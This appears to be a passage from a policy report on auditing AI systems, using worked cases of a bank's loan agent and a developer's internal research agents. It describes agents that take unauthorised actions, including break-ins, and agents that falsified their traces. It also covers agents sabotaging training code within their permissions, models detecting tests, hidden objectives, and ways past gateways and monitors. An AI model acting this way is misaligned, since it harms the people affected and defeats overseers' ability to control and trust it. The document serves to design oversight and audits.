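METR's current work at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2, since the team has broad access and studies the company as well as its models. The six days at OpenAI provided much less assurance because the investigators depended on records that OpenAI supplied. An auditor could hardly reach AAL-4 without a way to verify the hardware, because a company willing to deceive its auditors could show them one set of servers and do the sensitive work on another.

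A high level of assurance can also become outdated quickly. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models in November, 113 days after the date it assessed, and Anthropic had released newer models by then. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A regulator could make an approval valid only for a model with a given hash and a given version of the monitoring software. Attestation could check both every hour, and the company would need a new assessment before changing either.

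## Choosing requirements: two worked cases

A regulator can't demand every kind of evidence from every company. Resident evaluators would be excessive at a small bank, and a quarterly form would do little to restrain an AI company's own research agents. A drafter can choose requirements by following the same six steps each time: name the harm, identify the kind of property, choose the evidence, set the auditor's access, estimate the cost, and state what stays unchecked. The company sizes, thresholds and costs in both cases below are illustrative.

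### The bank's loan agent

The harm is that the bank refuses people who would have repaid, and they can't find out why. The agent may have misread a file, or it may treat a whole group worse. A misread file is a single event, and worse treatment of a group is measured as a rate. Neither is a disposition of the model, so the auditor can do most of the checking without access to its internals. The drafter has four possible requirements to consider: a decision log, error and disparity rates, a handover rule, and an explanation of the model.

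The log comes first because the auditor needs it to check almost everything else. It should record which version of the lending policy the agent used. Guda and colleagues deployed an identity-checking agent that kept requiring extra checks from customers who no longer needed them, because an outdated policy was still among the documents it consulted. Internal auditors, not security testers, found the fault. A simple search would have found it if every record had included the policy version.

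Error rates are harder to obtain, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random sample of them. As an illustration, if it made 200 such loans and 15% of the borrowers defaulted, at a loss of €6,000 each, the experiment would cost €180,000. It might also break rules against lending to people who seem unlikely to repay. A regulator can reasonably settle for the deferral rule's quarterly comparison with loan officers' decisions, although this measures agreement rather than accuracy.

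Auditors need many applications to detect a disparity in refusal rates. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 31% and 36%, at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 1,400 applications from each of the two groups. A hypothetical district that receives 20 applications a month from each group would take nearly six years to reach that number. Under the rule, auditors should therefore compare groups of similar districts, and use paired applications to investigate small districts.

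The handover rule is worth keeping because it can prevent a wrong refusal, whereas the log and the rates only reveal one afterwards. An explanation of the model's internal workings is not worth requiring here, because the bank rents the model and two competent analysts can find conflicting circuits in the same model. The auditor can instead test the reasons the bank gives. If a refusal letter cites low income and high debts, the auditor reruns the application many times with a higher income and lower debts. If the agent still usually refuses, the letter was wrong or incomplete. This test doesn't work when a loan officer made the decision, so the auditor has to question the officer about those refusals.

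To do all this, the supervisor needs the bank's records, the credit bureau's list of queries, the model version and run identifiers from the AI company, and the right to submit test applications.

The main cost is staff time. Loan officers would spend 800 hours a year on referred cases and 240 on the quarterly samples, which would cost €62,400 at €60 an hour. Fifteen days of an auditor's time at €1,200 a day would add €18,000, and the test runs would add perhaps €1,000. The total is about €81,000, or about €2 for each of the bank's 40,000 applications. All these figures are illustrative.

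Nobody will have checked how the agent would behave in a recession, or whether the loan officers have the same biases as the agent. People who never apply because they expect a refusal leave no record.

### What the right to an explanation adds

Article 86 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that significantly affect a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide the explanation, so an applicant has to ask the bank even if a software firm built the agent. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that the right does not cover how the system produced its output. A bank can therefore meet the requirement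 with good records, without interpreting the model.

For example, the bank might write in its letter that its agent recommended refusal with a confidence of 0.84, and that a loan officer then refused the loan because the applicant's stated income was 24% above the bank's records (illustrative figures). The recommendation and the officer's decision come from the log's fields for the agent's output and the human review. The reason for the refusal comes from the fields for the sources and the deferral checks.

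A bank without any of these records could send the same letter by describing what usually happens. The applicant couldn't tell the difference, and the supervisor might not be able to either. The logging duties that could expose this don't start until December 2027, and a bank relying on the grace period for systems already in service may never have to meet them.

Whether banks already owe the explanation is open to argument. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 didn't change, and Article 86 is in a chapter that the amendments didn't postpone. But a bank could cite the postponed section on classifying high-risk systems. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Data-protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions, so it may cover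 a refusal the agent made alone, whether or not Article 86 applies.

US law has a standard that is easier to audit. Guda and colleagues cite Regulation B, which requires a lender's reasons for a refusal to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". An auditor can test accuracy by comparing letters with logs and rerunning applications, but has no similar test for "meaningful". European supervisors could say in their guidance that the reasons in the letter must match those the bank recorded when it made the decision.

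### A frontier developer's own agents

An AI company runs agents that write code, launch experiments and help train its next model. The relevant harms are actions nobody authorised, such as the break-ins at Australia's Medicare portal and at Hugging Face. The drafter can write pass conditions for whether an agent had permission for a particular action (a relation between two events) and for the share of harmful actions that the company's monitors catch (a rate). The drafter can't yet write one for whether the agent would overstep its limits in a new situation (a disposition).

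Permission checks should come first because they can stop an action before it does damage. The rule could require that each agent's login works only for the tools and sites its task needs, and that a gateway the agents can't edit blocks everything else. An evaluator tests this by using an agent's login to attempt, say, 200 forbidden actions, all of which must fail. The agent's model takes no part in the test, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model can recognise when it's being tested. But capable agents may find routes that no evaluator thought of, so the evaluator should also have a strong model try to get past the gateway.

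Investigators can use traces to reconstruct what happened only if agents can't falsify them, and some agents did falsify them in the Hugging Face incident. The rule should therefore require the company to compare traces with the gateway's own records. The evaluator tests the monitors by planting records in every environment where agents run. The rule needs a minimum catch rate, a deadline for human review, and a limit on false alarms low enough that reviewers have time to read the real ones.

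Internal evidence, such as probe results, should serve only as leads, and the company should preserve any model involved in a serious incident.

On-site evaluators are justified at the AI company because nobody outside it sees its internal agents, and only someone with broad access is likely to find an environment that the company forgot to list. They aren't justified at the bank, where a refused applicant can complain.

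Existing law provides little of this access. Kwon and Casper report that California's SB 53 covers internal use and requires quarterly risk summaries, but doesn't require the test data behind them and has no mechanism for independent verification. Some of its duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively", which the law doesn't define. A drafter could replace that word with a numerical threshold. For illustration, the duties could apply to any group of agents that has access to the internet or to training code and takes more than 1,000 actions a day.

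Under the EU's AI Act, a company's use of its own system can count as putting it into service, although systems built solely for scientific research are exempt. The Digital Omnibus text (Council of the EU, 2026) lets the AI Office inspect companies that build systems on their own models. Its officials may enter business premises, examine data and take copies, but only within the Union, so they could not physically inspect an agent running in a Californian data centre. Research agents also do not clearly fit any of the Act's high-risk uses, so inspectors may find few detailed duties to check.

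Using illustrative figures throughout, four evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $2 million a year, and five reviewers, enough to cover every hour of the week, would cost another $1 million. If the agents take 10 million actions a day and a model reads 2,000 tokens about each, at 10 cents per million tokens, that adds $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year. The total of about $3.7 million is 0.75% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

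An agent can still do harm within its permissions. One allowed to write training code could insert a subtle flaw into the next model, and its actions might pass through the gateway and look like ordinary work in the traces and the monitors' output.

| Step | Bank's loan agent | Developer's own agents |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Wrong or unequal refusals that applicants can't challenge | Actions nobody authorised |
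| Kind of property | Facts about events; rates | Relations between events; rates; a disposition |
| Evidence required | Decision log, disparity rates, handover rule, tests of stated reasons | Permission checks, protected traces, monitoring tests, on-site evaluators |
| Evidence not used as a pass condition | Explanation of the model's internals | Probes and other internal evidence, used only as leads |
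| Access | Bank records, bureau's query list, test applications | Gateway, traces, monitors, staff and every agent environment |
| Yearly cost | About €81,000, or €2 per application (illustrative) | About $3.7 million (illustrative) |
| Left unchecked | Behaviour in a recession; prejudice that officers share; people who never apply | Harm within permissions; behaviour in untested situations |

### What happened to New York City's hiring audits

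New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, shows how a rule based on simple arithmetic can go wrong. An employer that screens candidates with an automated tool must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that it uses the tool. The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

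For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. They couldn't conclude that the others had broken the law, because employers judge for themselves whether it applies to their tools. The law covers only tools whose output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions, so two firms could use the same software and only one would need an audit. An employer could also commission an audit, dislike the result and keep it private. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, which may be less than the cost of losing a discrimination case.

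The remedy is to require declarations from the whole sector. Every employer above a certain size could file a short one that names its hiring tools, or confirms it has none, and describes how it uses their scores. Failing to file would then be a breach in itself. The regulator also needs the power to overrule a declaration. Under Article 80 of the AI Act, an authority can reclassify a system that its provider wrongly labelled as not high-risk, and the provider faces fines if it mislabelled the system to avoid the rules.

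Many of the published audits revealed little about the tools. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 they could find. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. But 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, which can greatly change the ratios. Suppose the tool in the example above also assessed 50 people whose sex was not recorded, and all of them were women. If it rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27%, and the ratio 0.53. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 90/150, or 60%, and the ratio 1.2.

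By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, and the figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones. Some audits didn't use real applicants, and at least one drew its scores from a random-number generator. An employer can also rely on pooled data that includes few or none of its own decisions.

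The city's rules allowed this partly because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes, they let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A better rule would require the auditor to use data on the employer's own recent decisions and report the range of results possible given the missing data. It would treat the audit as inconclusive if that range crosses the limit, and state what the employer must do after a bad result.

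Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller audited the responsible city agency in December 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The city relied on complaints, yet 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the agency. Applicants who receive no notice are also unlikely to know they have anything to complain about.

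Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. The agency declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, citing limited resources. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the agency no power to investigate proactively, but the comptroller concluded that it could.

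A drafter should therefore write duties for the regulator as well. The law could require a set number of random inspections each year, rechecks of some of them by a second team, and test calls to the complaints line. The regulator's funding matters as much as the law's wording. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reported that the agency has a new commissioner, a bigger budget and more staff, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools.

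### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in about 482,000 diesel cars that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering position, speed and air pressure. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during a test, so the cars passed, but in ordinary driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

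The test had a clear limit, and any laboratory could repeat it. But because its conditions were fixed, the company knew what to program for. US law already banned such software, but laboratory tests couldn't reveal it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on public roads with portable instruments on board. One Volkswagen that had passed in the laboratory emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road.

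The rule should require the same property to be measured in tests and in ordinary use, and should limit the gap between the results. Suppose the loan agent refuses 31% of invented applications but 38% of real ones with matching finances. The bank should have to explain the difference or fail the audit. For the AI company, the evaluator could compare how often agents attempt forbidden actions in tests and in similar real work. The rule should apply whatever causes the gap, because a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to.

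A regulator also needs a way to act when a system passes every test and still does harm. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, if an authority finds that a compliant high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the company to remove the risk. Companies may find this unfair, since they can't know in advance what will trigger it, but the article itself requires correction and doesn't impose a fine.

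### Whether to require what nobody can yet check

Some properties, such as the absence of hidden objectives, have no reliable test. A regulator can leave them out of the rules until one exists, or require them now in the hope that methods develop.

The best case for leaving model internals out of the requirements begins with the difficulty of enforcement. New York's agency missed most of the potential problems in audits, even though the audits consisted largely of division, so it would have had little chance of checking claims about a model's inner workings. A requirement that nobody can check also favours companies that make confident claims over those that admit uncertainty. An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional adds that some of what a neural network does may have no explanation a person could follow, because developers grow networks through training and don't design them part by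 part. It concludes that rules requiring perfect explainability "are unlikely to age well". Its evidence comes from early work on sparse autoencoders, but leading interpretability teams have themselves since moved away from seeking complete explanations. The argument is weaker against a rule that requires only partial evidence.

Nobody can check some of the most dangerous properties, and companies have little commercial reason to pay for methods that might delay their own products. Laws have forced companies to develop technology before. In 1970 the US Congress ordered cuts of about 90% in several pollutants from new cars before manufacturers knew how to achieve them. The deadlines slipped, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. However, inspectors could already measure exhaust gases, so everyone could tell whether a design worked. No such measurement exists for hidden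 objectives. Without one, a law can end up like Local Law 144, which quickly created a market for auditors, some of whom sold audits that measured nothing.

The requirements should depend on the system. For the loan agent, a regulator can rely on what auditors can already check, because most of the harm shows up in records and rates. Those checks aren't enough for the developer's agents, but a pass-or-fail rule on hidden objectives would produce only paperwork. The regulator could instead require the company to fund independent attempts to find objectives planted in test models, and to publish how many the investigators miss. Until the results are good enough, agents would need a person's approval to change the monitoring software or start a large training run.

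This would give the company a reason to want better methods, because those methods would allow its agents to do more. The standard for lifting the restriction would have to be demanding. Even if investigators found the planted objective in each of 20 models, the regulator could be 95% confident only that they catch more than 86% of such objectives, and objectives that nobody planted may be harder to find.
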